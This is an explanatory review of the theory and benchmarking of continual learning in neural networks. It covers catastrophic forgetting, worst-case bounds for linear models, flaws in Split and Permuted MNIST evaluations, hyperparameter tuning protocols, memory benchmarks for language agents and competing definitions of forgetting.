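# Theoretical foundations of continual learning: what benchmarks could not settle about forgetting

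## Learning tasks in sequence and the problem of forgetting

Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks, with little or no access to data from earlier tasks. Each task is a dataset, or a distribution of data, with its own inputs and labels. The model is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training the network on a new task tends to make it worse at earlier ones, a persistent problem called forgetting. Most research in the field consists of developing remedies and comparing their scores on standard sequences of tasks. A smaller body of mathematical work concerns how much a model can forget and under what conditions the forgetting fades.

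*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of engineers who want a pedestrian detector for self-driving cars that works in several countries, but who can drive their car in only one country at a time. They train the detector in the first country until it performs well there, then ship the car to the next and train again, perhaps returning to some countries later. The detector's job stays the same, but its inputs change because a desert road looks very different from a city street. The question is whether, at the end of the trip, the detector still works in all the places it has been.

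If the engineers had kept every recording, they could train on all the countries' data together. This method, called joint training, is the usual reference point for a continual learner. It takes a lot of computation, and storage limits or privacy rules may forbid it. Even so, *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) reports that practitioners tend to retrain the whole network from scratch at intervals, because training the existing network further, even on old and new data together, often gives unsatisfactory results.

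### Why new training overwrites old

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. At each step, the training program computes the loss, which measures the network's error on the current data. It then finds the small change to each weight that would lower the loss fastest and applies all the changes at once. When the network trains on a new task, this computation does not use data from the old tasks, so nothing prevents a change that ruins performance on them.

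A model with two weights can show forgetting. It predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ for an input (x₁, x₂), and both weights start at 0. The first task has a single example, the input (1, 0) with correct answer 1. Training raises w₁ to 1 and leaves w₂ at 0. The second task also has one example, the input (1, 1) with correct answer 0. The model answers 1, which is too high. Because both inputs are 1, gradient descent lowers both weights by equal amounts until they reach 0.5 and −0.5. The model now answers the second task correctly, but its answer to the first has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

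The weights 1 and −1 would have solved both tasks. Gradient descent stopped before reaching them because it had already solved the only task whose data it was using. Lack of capacity does not explain forgetting in real networks either. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi point out that a network that forgets when it trains on two tasks in turn can learn both if the training alternates between their examples.

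Researchers in the 1980s expected some interference of this kind, but thought it might be mild. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had guessed in 1986 that the many small weight changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier learning. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen found that the interference could be severe. In their experiment, which French (1999) describes in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, a network first mastered 17 sums involving the number one and then practised 17 sums involving the number two. Within five rounds of the new practice, its score on the old sums dropped from 100% to 20%. The score fell to 1% after five more rounds and to zero by the fifteenth. McCloskey and Cohen called this forgetting catastrophic because people who learn a second list of word pairs lose the first list gradually. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition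 memory*, reported the same rapid loss of well-learned material in a different family of memory models.

Researchers found early on that some networks that failed every test on the old material could relearn it very quickly, French notes, so part of the knowledge must have survived in the weights. Other networks had no such advantage. How much a network has forgotten therefore depends on the test, and the theorems use several definitions of forgetting that do not always agree.

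Freezing the two-weight model's weights after its first task would preserve its performance on that task perfectly, but the model could not then learn the second. Stability means keeping performance on tasks already learned, and plasticity means the ability to learn the next task well. The tension between them is older than deep learning, and *The stability-plasticity dilemma* (Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin, 2013) treats it as a constraint on biological nervous systems too.

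### Three versions of the problem

The difficulty of a sequence of tasks depends heavily on what the model must answer at test time. Van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, illustrate this with Split MNIST, a benchmark that divides handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each (0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on). In the task-incremental setting, the model is told which pair an image comes from and only has to choose between those two digits. In the domain-incremental setting, it isn't told the pair and only has to say whether the image shows the first or second digit of its pair, which in this benchmark means whether the digit is even or odd. In the class-incremental setting, it must name the digit, choosing among all the classes seen so far.

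The pedestrian detector is domain-incremental because it has to detect the same thing in every country. A phone app that learns new plant species each month and has to distinguish all the species it has learned would be class-incremental.

Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, ran Split MNIST in all three settings. Their two baselines, plain sequential training with no remedy and joint training, gave these average accuracies over the five tasks:

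| Training | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, no remedy | 84.3% | 60.1% | 19.9% |
| Joint | 99.7% | 98.6% | 98.2% |

Joint training scores nearly the same in every column, but the accuracy of sequential training collapses. The figure of 19.9% is about what a network scores when it gets only the last pair of digits right. Class-incremental learning is difficult partly because the network has to distinguish, say, a 1 from a 2 without ever having trained on the two together. In the task-incremental setting, by contrast, the model knows which task it faces, so one could avoid forgetting entirely by training a separate network for each task. The sensible aim there is to improve on separate networks, either by using less memory or by letting what the network learned on one task help with another.

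### Three families of remedy

De Lange, Aljundi and colleagues (2019), in *A continual learning survey*, sort the remedies into three families.

Regularization methods add a penalty to the new task's loss for moving the weights away from values that worked for earlier tasks. In elastic weight consolidation, an early and widely copied example, the penalty is larger for weights that seem to have mattered more to the old tasks, so training on the new task mostly changes the other weights.

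Replay methods mix examples of old tasks into the training data for the new one. The examples are either a small set of saved real data or imitations generated by a second model.

Parameter isolation reserves separate weights for each task, either by adding new branches to the network or by masking off parts of a fixed one. Training on a new task then cannot damage the weights reserved for earlier tasks, but someone usually has to specify the task at test time so that the right weights are active.

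*SPARS* (2026), which proposes its own method, still sorts earlier methods into these families and adds hybrids. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, add a family that alters the gradient step itself. They also note that the classical setting assumes that a model learns during a training stage before release, that its weights hold what it has learned, and that gradient steps change those weights. Work on language models now departs from all three assumptions, for example by giving a system an external memory that it can write to after release. The mathematics of forgetting has developed mostly around the classical setting.

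### How a benchmark is scored

Suppose a network learns three tasks in sequence, each a choice between two classes, and the experimenters test it on all three after it learns each one. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

| Tested | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| After training on task 1 | 95 | 58 | 52 |
| After training on task 2 | 70 | 94 | 56 |
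| After training on task 3 | 55 | 80 | 93 |

The main measure is the final average accuracy, which is the mean of the bottom row, (55 + 80 + 93) / 3 = 76. This average alone doesn't distinguish forgetting old tasks from being unable to learn new ones. After two tasks, a network that scores 0 on the first and 100 on the second has the same average as one that learned the first perfectly and then could not learn the second at all.

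Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, therefore measure forgetting separately. For each earlier task, they subtract the network's current accuracy from its best accuracy before the latest stage. Here, accuracy has fallen from 95% to 55% on task 1 and from 94% to 80% on task 2, so average forgetting is the mean of 40 and 14, or 27 points. The measure is still in use. *Comparison of Input-Data Matrix Representations Used for Continual Learning* (2026) defines stability as one minus average forgetting, which gives 0.73 for this network.

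Backward transfer is the effect of later training on earlier tasks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, compute it as the final accuracy on a task minus the accuracy right after the network trained on it, averaged over all tasks but the last. Here that gives ((55 − 95) + (80 − 94)) / 2 = −27, the forgetting figure with its sign reversed. The two measures do not always match in size. In an example from Chaudhry and colleagues, accuracy on a task goes from 70 to 80, 60 and then 50 percent as the network trains on four tasks. Forgetting, measured from the peak, is 30 points. Backward transfer is −20 because it is measured from the initial 70, so it does not reflect the temporary improvement.

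Backward transfer can also be positive. On a sequence of 20 rotated-digit tasks, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method gained an average of 5 points on earlier tasks after a single pass through the data, but lost 2 points with five passes per task.

Forward transfer runs the other way, from earlier training to tasks still to come. It needs entries that many published tables leave out: the accuracy on each task just before the network trains on it, minus the accuracy of the untrained network. For task 2 that is 58 − 50 = 8, for task 3 it is 56 − 50 = 6, and the average is 7 points. (The 52 in the table plays no part.)

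Chaudhry and colleagues also test whether the network has become too rigid to learn well, which none of these figures shows directly. They compare its accuracy on the newest task with that of a jointly trained model, and call the shortfall intransigence. If joint training on all three tasks reached 96 on task 3, the continual learner's 93 would mean an intransigence of 3 points.

### What a guarantee says

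All the numbers above describe particular networks after particular sequences of tasks, and a different dataset or task order might give quite different results. A guarantee is a theorem about every case that satisfies its assumptions, including cases nobody has tried.

The worst case is the most forgetting that any permitted collection of tasks can produce. An upper bound is a level that forgetting cannot exceed on any of these collections. Researchers normally prove a lower bound on the worst case by constructing tasks on which the learner forgets at least a certain amount, which means no valid upper bound can be below that amount. Such a lower bound applies to the learner in the theorem, and leaves open whether a better algorithm could forget less on the same tasks.

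Bounds usually depend on k, the number of tasks the model has fitted so far, counting repeats. The rate is how fast the bound shrinks as k grows. At a rate of 1/k, doubling k halves the bound. At 1/√k, halving the bound requires quadrupling k.

In the two-weight model, forgetting shrinks when the tasks are repeated. After the model had learned the second task, its squared error on the first was 0.5² = 0.25. If the model is trained again on the first task and then the second, the weights become 0.75 and −0.75, and the error falls to 0.0625. Each further round divides it by four. But this pair of tasks is a favorable case, and a worst-case bound must also cover collections of tasks on which the error falls far more slowly.

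Evron and colleagues proved bounds of that kind in 2022 for linear models, whose predictions are weighted sums of their inputs, as in the two-weight model. They define forgetting as the average squared error over the tasks seen so far. When a model with d weights cycles through T tasks, for T of three or more, forgetting after k fits is at most T²/√k and also at most T²d/k, while for some collections of tasks it is on the order of T²/k. With three tasks, the first upper bound is 9/√k. Because they scale the problem so that the error on a task cannot exceed 1, this bound is uninformative until k exceeds 81. At k = 10,000 it limits the average error to 0.09. The second upper bound is tighter only once k exceeds d², which is a million fits for a model with a thousand weights. The proof does not determine where the worst case lies between the upper and lower bounds.

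"Catastrophic" forgetting ordinarily means a severe loss of old skills, like the one McCloskey and Cohen saw. The linear theory has a stricter definition, under which forgetting is catastrophic when worst-case forgetting does not shrink to zero as training goes on. A model could therefore lose a great deal at first and still not meet this definition.

These theorems often assume that the model is overparameterized and that the tasks are jointly realizable. A model is overparameterized when it has more adjustable parameters than it needs to fit the training data exactly. The two-weight model is overparameterized for each of its tasks, because a whole line of weight settings fits the task's one example. Tasks are jointly realizable when a single setting of the weights solves all of them perfectly, as the weights 1 and −1 do in the example. A model can be overparameterized even when its tasks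 are not jointly realizable. If annotators in one country mark cyclists as pedestrians and annotators in another do not, two nearly identical pictures can have opposite labels. A large enough detector might still fit both labels by using trivial differences between the pictures, but if the pictures are exactly the same, no detector can, so every training method fails, including joint training.

Evron and colleagues consider joint realizability reasonable for very wide networks, or where the labels contain no noise and follow one underlying rule. It is still a strong condition, because it ensures that a perfect solution exists for the learner to approach. A learner can nevertheless forget under this condition, as the two-weight model did.

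## What the benchmarks showed and what they left undecided

By 2018, researchers had published several methods that seemed to prevent most forgetting. Many of the supporting scores came from two benchmarks made from the same handwritten digits, and better-designed experiments soon overturned several of the conclusions. Some of the faults these experiments exposed are easy to fix, but other questions about forgetting remain open however good the benchmark is.

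### Two benchmarks from one set of digits

MNIST is a collection of 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. In Split MNIST, each of the five two-digit tasks has about 12,000 training images. Permuted MNIST keeps all ten digits in every task. For each new task, the experimenter draws one random rearrangement of the pixel positions and applies it to every image. People see only noise, but a simple network that treats the pixels as an unordered list can learn the scrambled digits as easily as the originals. Van de Ven and Tolias used ten such tasks, with images of 1,024 pixels.

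Neither recipe specifies how the network gives its answer. A classifier has one output for each class and picks the class with the highest output. With separate output heads, each task has its own outputs, and the experimenter tells the network which head to use at test time. With a shared head, the network picks from all the classes.

Suppose a network has trained on the first four tasks of Split MNIST and then receives an image of a 1. Farquhar and Gal (2018), in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, point out that with a shared head it may classify the image as a 7, a digit it trained on more recently. With separate heads, it only has to choose between 0 and 1, so it can score perfectly on the first task even if it would classify every 1 as a 7 with a shared head.

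Some researchers object to using Permuted MNIST as a test of forgetting. Ian Goodfellow and others introduced it in 2013 to find out whether networks form high-level concepts that they can reuse when the pixels are scrambled, and the evidence suggested that they do not. Other researchers then adopted it to test forgetting. But a newly scrambled image looks like nothing the network was trained on, so the network's first answers are uncertain. In most real settings, new inputs resemble old ones, and the network confidently gives them old labels. Nearly every proposed method did well on Permuted MNIST, so it was a poor way to choose between them.

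Farquhar and Gal drew up five requirements for a fair test:

- Inputs from later tasks resemble earlier ones closely enough that the network sometimes mistakes them for old classes.
- All tasks share one output head.
- Nobody tells the network at test time which task an input belongs to.
- The network cannot retrain freely on old tasks.
- The sequence has more than two tasks.

They illustrate these with a Mars rover that drives onto new kinds of terrain. It uses the same motors everywhere, nobody rewires its sensors between terrains, and it cannot practise on old ground without driving back. They accept that some applications do not need all five, but they knew of no regularization method that had done well on a test that met all of them.

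### Scores that depended on a free hint

Split MNIST with a shared head is the simplest test that meets all five requirements. Farquhar and Gal used it to test elastic weight consolidation and variational continual learning, another regularization method, which treats earlier learning as a statistical prior for the next task. Both methods forgot the old tasks completely and were accurate only on the latest pair of digits. A replay method that trained on generated images of old digits was almost perfect.

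The differences disappeared when the experimenters gave each task its own head. They also disappeared when the network trained with a shared head and the experimenters blanked out the wrong tasks' outputs during testing. So revealing the task at test time was enough to make a failing method look successful. Moving to Fashion-MNIST, a harder set of clothing images, did not expose the problem while the test still revealed the task.

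One comparison also showed that a method's gain came from its stored data. The published version of variational continual learning could keep a small sample of old data and train on it just before testing. With 40 stored examples per task, it did much better than without them, but a version that kept the examples and dropped the regularization across tasks did about as well.

Some requirements mattered more than others in practice. When Farquhar and Gal let the network cycle through the tasks several times, the regularization methods still did badly, so breaking the rule against retraining did not hide their weakness. The number of tasks did matter, because variational continual learning with stored examples looked as good as generative replay after two tasks, and a difference appeared only over the longer sequence.

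Van de Ven and Tolias measured the effect of the hint across more methods. They ran both benchmarks in the task-incremental, domain-incremental and class-incremental settings. Only the task-incremental setting supplies the hint. Synaptic intelligence is a regularization method like elastic weight consolidation, but it estimates differently which weights matter. Learning without forgetting records the old network's outputs for the new task's images and trains the network to keep producing them, without storing old data. Deep generative replay uses generated images instead of stored ones. The table below gives average accuracies in percent.

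| Method | Split, task | Split, domain | Split, class | Permuted, task | Permuted, domain | Permuted, class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 87.2 | 59.2 | 19.9 | 81.8 | 78.5 | 17.3 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 98.6 | 64.0 | 20.0 | 94.7 | 94.3 | 25.0 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 99.1 | 65.4 | 20.0 | 94.8 | 95.3 | 29.3 |
| Learning without forgetting | 99.6 | 71.5 | 23.9 | 69.8 | 72.6 | 22.6 |
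| Deep generative replay | 99.5 | 95.7 | 90.8 | 92.5 | 95.1 | 92.2 |

Elastic weight consolidation appears to nearly solve forgetting in the task-incremental setting of Split MNIST, but in the class-incremental setting, with the same images in the same order, it does no better than having no remedy at all. Results also differ between benchmarks. Learning without Forgetting beats both regularization methods in every setting on Split MNIST, but on Permuted MNIST it does worse than plain sequential training when the model knows the task. Van de Ven and Tolias suggest that the method needs new images that look somewhat like the old ones, and scrambling the pixels removes any likeness.

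Earlier papers had reported that elastic weight consolidation failed even on the task-incremental version of Split MNIST. Van de Ven and Tolias got 98.6% accuracy with the same method by making the penalty for moving weights away from their old values several orders of magnitude stronger than researchers usually tried. The method bases a weight's importance on how sharply the network's predictions respond to changes in it. Telling two digits apart is so easy that these responses almost vanish by the end of training, so every weight gets a tiny importance score and the penalty is too weak without a huge multiplier. The earlier failures were real, but they reflected the range of penalty strengths that researchers had tried.

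### A baseline that keeps only its stored examples

Prabhu, Torr and Dokania (2020), in *GDumb*, questioned the field's progress with a deliberately crude method. According to *FETCH* (2024), which builds on it, GDumb fills a fixed number of memory slots with examples as they arrive, keeping the classes balanced. When the memory is full and a new class appears, it discards examples from the largest class to make room. After each task it throws away the old network and trains a new one from scratch on the stored examples alone, so it does nothing to preserve what the earlier network learned.

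GDumb nevertheless outperformed many purpose-built methods. According to *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (2024), GDumb's central claim is that the final memory alone is enough to recover those methods' performance. If so, their scores were not evidence that they had retained anything from the thousands of examples they saw but did not store.

*Random Representations* similarly challenges another assumption, that online continual learning methods learn useful features. Its baseline passes the raw pixels through a fixed random transformation instead of training a deep network to extract features. These random features consistently beat the ones that the online continual learning methods had learned. This implies that those methods were learning poor features, a problem distinct from forgetting that a forgetting score would not isolate.

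*Practical Recommendations for Replay-based Continual Learning Methods* (2022) objects that GDumb is not a valid continual learning strategy, since it retrains from scratch for every new task instead of adapting the model. *FETCH* adds that licences or privacy rules may forbid storing raw data. These are good reasons not to deploy GDumb, but they do not excuse the methods that performed worse, because a method meant to carry knowledge forward should outperform one that keeps only a small set of examples.

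The objection about retraining has some merit, because accuracy tables leave out how much computation a method uses. In their supplement, Prabhu and colleagues varied the number of training passes over the memory. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a version with 500 stored images reached 28.4% after 8 passes, 39.9% after 64 and 47.5% after 512. With the same stored data, 64 times as much training added 19 points. A comparison that fixes the memory but ignores computation can therefore favour whichever method trains longest.

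### Tuning on one dataset and testing on another

A hyperparameter is a setting that the experimenter chooses before training, such as the size of the gradient steps or the strength of a penalty. In the usual protocol, the experimenter runs a whole sequence of tasks many times with different hyperparameters, picks the best settings, and reports a score on that same sequence. Nobody could do this in deployment, where the data for later tasks does not exist when the first task begins. Cha and Cho (2024), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, list many well-known papers in which the experimenters even chose the settings on the test data.

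Their alternative has two phases. They tune each algorithm on a sequence from one dataset, then apply the chosen settings unchanged to a sequence with the same structure from another. In the tuning phase, they try 30 random combinations of hyperparameters for each algorithm on five orderings of the classes. The study took more than 8,000 runs across all algorithms and datasets.

In the main experiment, Cha and Cho drew two sets of 100 classes from the ImageNet photograph collection, with no class in common. Each set became a sequence of ten tasks with ten classes each, and the algorithms could store 2,000 images. In the tuning phase, which used the first set, accuracy rose roughly in order of publication, as the original papers had reported. The papers introducing FOSTER, BEEF and MEMO, the newest algorithms, had reported small gains over an older one, DER. On the second set, all three scored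 clearly below WA, BiC and PODNet, which are older than DER, while DER still performed strongly. BEEF's training broke down numerically for some random seeds in both phases.

The two sets of classes come from the same collection, so the change was mild. Cha and Cho also tried smaller sets of 50 classes, tuning on one kind of image and testing on another. DER stayed ahead in most cases, although FOSTER beat it in one of the low-similarity tests. iCaRL, a well-known method, did worse than plain replay in most cases.

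Results were similar for pretrained models, which start with general visual features learned from a large dataset. With settings tuned on photographs of birds, EASE, the newest of the algorithms that work directly with those features, did much worse than the older RanPAC on two harder variants of ImageNet. But RanPAC became unstable on certain tasks in some of the low-similarity tests.

The drop may have occurred because years of tuning on the same few datasets produced algorithms that suit only those datasets, or because the newer algorithms are sound but need careful retuning each time. The difference hardly matters to someone with a real stream of tasks, who has no future data to retune on. The protocol fixes this fault, but it still tests only sequences with the same number of tasks and classes as the ones used for tuning.

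### Counting memory, passes and computing time

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LibContinual*, reimplemented 19 algorithms in one software library. They largely reproduced the published results, coming within two percentage points for most of the algorithms. They were concerned about the conditions under which researchers had obtained those results.

Most evaluations let the network go over each task's data many times. Li and colleagues allowed a single pass in batches of ten images, as if the data came from a live stream. On CIFAR-10, elastic weight consolidation ended at 10.0%, no better than guessing among ten classes. iCaRL reached 42.8%. L2P, which keeps a pretrained network frozen and learns only a small set of extra inputs to steer it, reached 87.6%. On ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, every method that trained its network from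 scratch stayed below 8%. Li and colleagues note that such gains may come more from the pretrained network than from the continual learning method added to it.

Memory use is hard to compare because methods store different things. Replay methods keep images, elastic weight consolidation keeps information about an old model, and other methods add weights with every task. Li and colleagues measured all of this in megabytes, excluding the main network. On CIFAR-10, iCaRL's accuracy rose from about 35% with 4 MB to 91.4% with 100 MB. WA, another replay method, reached only 82.3% with nearly the same amount of memory. But 100 MB would hold about 32,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, uncompressed. With that much memory, replay is close to joint training, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about learning with limited access to old data.

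DER, the algorithm that held up in Cha and Cho's test, looks worse under the same accounting because its total number of weights grows in proportion to the number of tasks. Cha and Cho also compared training times, following a 2023 paper by Prabhu and others on continual learning under a computing budget. BiC, BEEF and MEMO took at least as long to train as DER and did not outperform it.

Farquhar and Gal had already suggested plotting accuracy against training time over a wide range of settings, instead of reporting the time of the most accurate run. When they did this on Split MNIST, variational continual learning was not accurate and generative replay was not fast at any setting they tried. A table of best accuracies would have shown the low accuracy but not the slow training.

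### Do language agents learn from experience?

A language agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running code or querying a database. Many agents keep their weights fixed after release and store experience as text, either as a full history in the model's input or as notes in an external memory. New experience therefore doesn't overwrite the weights, but it is still unclear whether it makes the agent better at later tasks.

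*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (October 2026) argues that many popular tests cannot show whether an agent has learned. They supply a finished history of conversations and then ask questions about it, which measures recall. For learning to have happened, a record must survive in storage, the agent must find it when it matters and use it, and the result must improve. A recall test covers at most the early steps. The paper proposes running the same agent twice on matched tasks, once with its accumulated memory and once with that memory reset, and measuring the difference in performance. It also recommends repeating the tests after a delay and after the agent has accumulated other experience.

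In one example, the paper gave an agent with the memory system Mem0 a growing number of training dialogues and tested it at intervals on the same 50 questions. After 64 dialogues, the agent with memory scored 3.2 points higher than the reset version, so an experiment that stopped there would have shown successful learning. But the agent with memory scored 10.4 points lower than the reset version after 128 dialogues and 11.6 points lower after 256.

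*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent's reward when it keeps its history with its reward when it starts each question afresh. In one of the benchmark's six domains, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database whose tables have obscure names. It may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and earns a higher reward the fewer it makes. Remembering what the names mean can save queries later, until a reorganisation halfway through makes some of that knowledge wrong. The gain is the reward with history minus the reward without it, divided by the gap between the reward without history and the maximum. If the agent averages 0.40 out of 1 without history and 0.55 with it, the gain is 0.15/0.60, or 25%.

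The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the input, had a gain of 25.4%. Asawa and colleagues conclude that this simple approach outperforms dedicated memory systems, but their results support a narrower claim when compared within each model. The table gives gains in percent with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Full history | Notepad | Other memory systems |
|---|---|---|---|
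| GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | Mem0 20.2 ± 5.9; ACE 8.6 ± 2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 ± 3.8 | 9.4 ± 3.0 | not tested |

Mem0 ties with the full history on GPT-5.4 at almost the same cost per run, and on Gemini the notepad has the higher estimate. ACE cost $62.80 per full run, more than three times as much as the full history on the same model, and gained less than half as much. The models date from April 2026 or earlier, the sequences contain only tens of problems, and the study did not test methods that update the weights.

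*SCLATE* (September 2026) reported more favorable results for memory systems. Across ten models, every kind of memory beat having none. An added memory system scored lower than the agent software's built-in memory in 11 of 50 comparisons. The choice of baseline explains part of the difference from the less favorable results, since having no memory is much easier to beat than having the full history in context.

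A benchmark for memory also needs tasks in which remembering earlier work helps with later work. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, June 2026) compared ordinary task sequences with controlled ones, in which partial solutions, evidence or workflows from earlier tasks were deliberately made useful later. Differences between memory designs barely showed on the ordinary sequences but were clearer on the controlled ones. On ordinary sequences and held-out tasks, the gains from memory were often small, and memory sometimes made performance worse.

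Newer benchmarks have moved towards measuring outcomes. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) scores the results of professional tasks and lets each agent's software decide what to keep. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) makes every task a small machine-learning research project and measures how earlier projects change the agent's starting point, exploration and final result.

### Questions that more runs cannot settle

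Experimenters have workable fixes for benchmarks that tune methods on data they shouldn't use, give the learner task labels, or don't count the memory it uses. But even a benchmark with all these fixes would consist of a finite number of runs, so it couldn't settle some questions about forgetting that concern every possible run.

Worst-case performance is the clearest example of what benchmarks could not settle. There are about 10⁹² ways to divide 100 classes into an ordered sequence of ten tasks with ten classes each. Cha and Cho tested five orderings per setting, which is more than is usual in the field. If an algorithm succeeds on five randomly drawn orderings, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 45% of all orderings, and testing more would quickly lower that bound. But no sample can rule out a rare ordering on which the algorithm fails badly, which would take an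 argument that covers all the orderings.

Sampling helps even less when the new sequences come from a different source. Li and colleagues arranged the classes of five image datasets in two ways. In one, each task was a whole dataset. In the other, each task was a random mixture of classes, so a handwritten 7 might appear alongside dogs and aeroplanes. RanPAC's final accuracy fell from 87.1% to 58.0% in the mixed arrangement, while that of MoE-Adapter4CL, another method with a pretrained network, rose from 52.9% to 76.8%. The ranking of the two methods reversed even though the images were the same, and nobody could have predicted either arrangement's results from the other's. Short sequences can also miss slow effects such as loss of plasticity, the gradual decline of a network's ability to learn new tasks.

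Benchmark runs cannot establish impossibility either. Elastic weight consolidation scores 20% on class-incremental Split MNIST, but the cause may be the method itself, its hyperparameters, or a limitation shared by all methods that keep no old examples. Its earlier failure in the task-incremental setting turned out to be due to its hyperparameters. A proof that no learner can succeed under given limits has to cover every possible learner, including those nobody has invented.

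Benchmarks can answer only some questions about cause. A ranking of methods does not show why one is ahead, especially when the methods differ in pretraining, memory and computing time. A controlled experiment can isolate what mattered in a particular case, as Farquhar and Gal did when they removed the regularization and kept the stored examples. But their experiment does not show why 40 examples per task were enough, or how many a different network and dataset would need.

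### The case for theory and the case for experiment

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) held a workshop on the theory of continual learning on 23 July 2021. The workshop's statement, ICML's *Theory and Foundation of Continual Learning*, says that theoretical understanding lags behind and that the literature offers little theoretical explanation of catastrophic forgetting. It asks what convergence guarantees a given method has, and how a replay method with limited memory should select the smallest set of examples that minimises forgetting.

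Finite tests cannot settle either question. A convergence guarantee describes what happens as training continues indefinitely, whereas Split MNIST stops after five tasks. As for the choice of examples, there are more than 10³¹ ways to pick ten images from the roughly 6,000 that MNIST has of a single digit. A benchmark can show which of a few selection rules performs best, but not whether that rule's choice is close to the best possible one. The organisers also had a practical motive, as they expected the answers to help researchers design better heuristics.

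The case for experiments is also strong. Researchers learned from them, without needing a theorem, that replay works and that pretraining helps. In van de Ven and Tolias's comparison, only methods that replayed old data, real or generated, passed 90% in the class-incremental setting, so practitioners knew what to try next. Experiments also exposed weak methods by showing that elastic weight consolidation fails with a shared output head, that GDumb matches more elaborate algorithms, and that recent gains vanish on a second dataset. A single well-chosen run can refute a general claim, and the field has learned a good deal from such refutations.

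Theorems also have limited relevance to practice. The linear-regression bounds of Evron and colleagues cover every collection of tasks that meets their assumptions, but the simpler upper bound is informative only for task sequences much longer than those in most benchmarks, and the networks in those benchmarks are not linear. The worst case may also be too contrived to resemble any real data stream. An engineer choosing a method for next month's data would learn more from Cha and Cho's protocol than from these bounds.

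The theoretical and experimental camps concede a good deal to each other. The workshop's statement credits empirical work and benchmarking with most of the significant advances of the preceding years. Van de Ven and Tolias, who work experimentally, warn that handwritten digits are unusually easy to imitate, so generative replay's success on them may not carry over to more complicated images. Li and colleagues found that accuracy rises steadily with the number of stored images, but they still call for a stronger theoretical account of why and when replay works best. They wrote this in December 2025, more than four years after the workshop asked which examples to store.

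## What counts as forgetting, and what can be bounded on unseen data

Researchers have to choose a formula for forgetting before they can prove anything about it, and their choice can change which of two learners counts as forgetting more. They also have to specify the data on which they measure it. A model's loss on old training examples is easy to compute if someone has kept them, but its loss on new examples from old tasks is usually what matters. PAC-Bayes bounds and algorithmic stability put upper limits on that loss for many kinds of model, but the limits are often too loose to be useful for real networks.

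### Five formulas

Suppose a model learns k tasks in sequence and has weights wᵢ after task i. A(j, i) is its accuracy on task i after learning task j. Lᵢ(w) is the average loss of weights w on the training examples of task i, and Rᵢ(w) is their expected loss on fresh data from that task. Joint training on all k tasks gives the weights v.

| Measure | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in accuracy | average over i < k of [max A(j, i) − A(k, i)], with j < k | how far accuracy on earlier tasks has fallen from its peak |
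| Average loss on tasks seen | (1/k) Σ Lᵢ(wₖ) | how badly the current model fits all the tasks so far |
| Rise in expected loss | average over i < k of [Rᵢ(wₖ) − Rᵢ(wᵢ)] | how much worse the model does on fresh data from a task than it did just after learning it |
| Gap to joint training | (1/k) Σ [Rᵢ(wₖ) − Rᵢ(v)] | how far the model falls short of one trained on everything together |
| Regret | Σ Lᵢ(wᵢ₋₁) − min Σ Lᵢ(w) | the model's total loss on tasks as they arrive, minus the total loss of the best fixed model |

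In their 2022 bounds, Evron and colleagues measured forgetting as the average loss on all tasks seen so far. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (Evron, Levinstein and colleagues, 2026) still defines it as the loss on previously seen tasks. Neither definition subtracts the loss the model had just after training on a task, so a task it never learned counts the same as one it learned and then lost. In their linear setting, this doesn't matter for training loss, because the model fits each task exactly when it trains on it, and any later loss is therefore a rise from zero. The tasks are also jointly realizable, meaning that a single model can fit them all, so joint training has zero loss too. On the training data, the average loss, the rise in loss and the gap to joint training are therefore the same quantity, apart from whether the average includes the latest task. They differ once the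 model fails to fit a task or no single model can fit them all.

Two classifiers show how much the measures can differ. One scores 60% on every task from start to finish. The other is the network from the earlier worked example, which reached 95%, 94% and 93% on three tasks as it learned them and finished at 55%, 80% and 93%. Suppose joint training would reach 96% on each task. The table gives percentage points, and lower is better in every row.

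| Measure | Steady classifier | Forgetful classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop from peak accuracy | 0 | 27 |
| Average error on all tasks at the end | 40 | 24 |
| Average shortfall from joint training | 36 | 20 |
| Average error on each task just after learning it | 40 | 6 |

The steady classifier does better only on the drop in accuracy, because its accuracy was low to begin with. A theorem that bounds this drop, or the rise in expected loss, can therefore hold for a model that has learned almost nothing. Such a bound is useful for evaluating a learner only alongside a second result on how well the model learns each task.

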